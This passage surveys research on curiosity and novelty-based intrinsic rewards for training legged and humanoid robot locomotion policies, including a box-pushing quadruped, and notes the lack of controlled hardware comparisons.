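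*Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) added a novelty bonus, random network distillation, with a weight of 2.0 while training a policy in simulation. Without the bonus, the robot barely lifted its feet, apparently to avoid falling, even though the reward already had a term for lifting them. The bonus depended only on the positions of the feet and the shape of the ground, so it specifically encouraged new footsteps. *Think on your feet* (2025) combined an imitation reward with a bonus of 1/√N, where N counts visits to similar states, so the bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth.

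*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) relies more on an intrinsic reward. A four-legged robot has to push a box to a target, and its task reward is sparse. The intrinsic reward favors situations in which the robot's actions can affect the box. A learned model predicts where the box will be after each of 64 possible movements, and the reward measures how much each prediction differs from their average. The reward is zero when the robot is far from the box, because every movement leaves the box in the same place, and positive when the robot is beside it, because only some movements push it. A third term discourages abrupt changes of command.

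In simulation, this method needed less experience than the alternatives, and a real robot then used the learned policy, without retraining, to push a box around an obstacle. But the robot could already walk, using a separate policy that the researchers had trained with an existing method. The influence reward also requires the designer to specify which object matters, so it still depends partly on the environment.

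Auxiliary predictions can have uses other than exploration. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) trains a policy network to predict the robot's torques, then drops that output when the policy runs on its own. It also penalises unpredictable torques, whereas a curiosity reward for prediction error would encourage them. This penalty does not specify a task, but it suppresses erratic movement, much as the hand-written penalties do.

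None of these studies compares curiosity with a hand-written reward in a controlled experiment on hardware. The benefit for the gear-driven humanoid appeared during simulated training, and the box-pushing robot demonstrated a finished policy. Escontrela and colleagues come closest, but their alternative to the hand-written terms was a style reward learned from a dog's motion. Walking may also be a poor test of curiosity, because a reward for speed gives feedback at every step and simulation provides plenty of practice. Exploration matters more when a robot must learn to push a box from a sparse reward.
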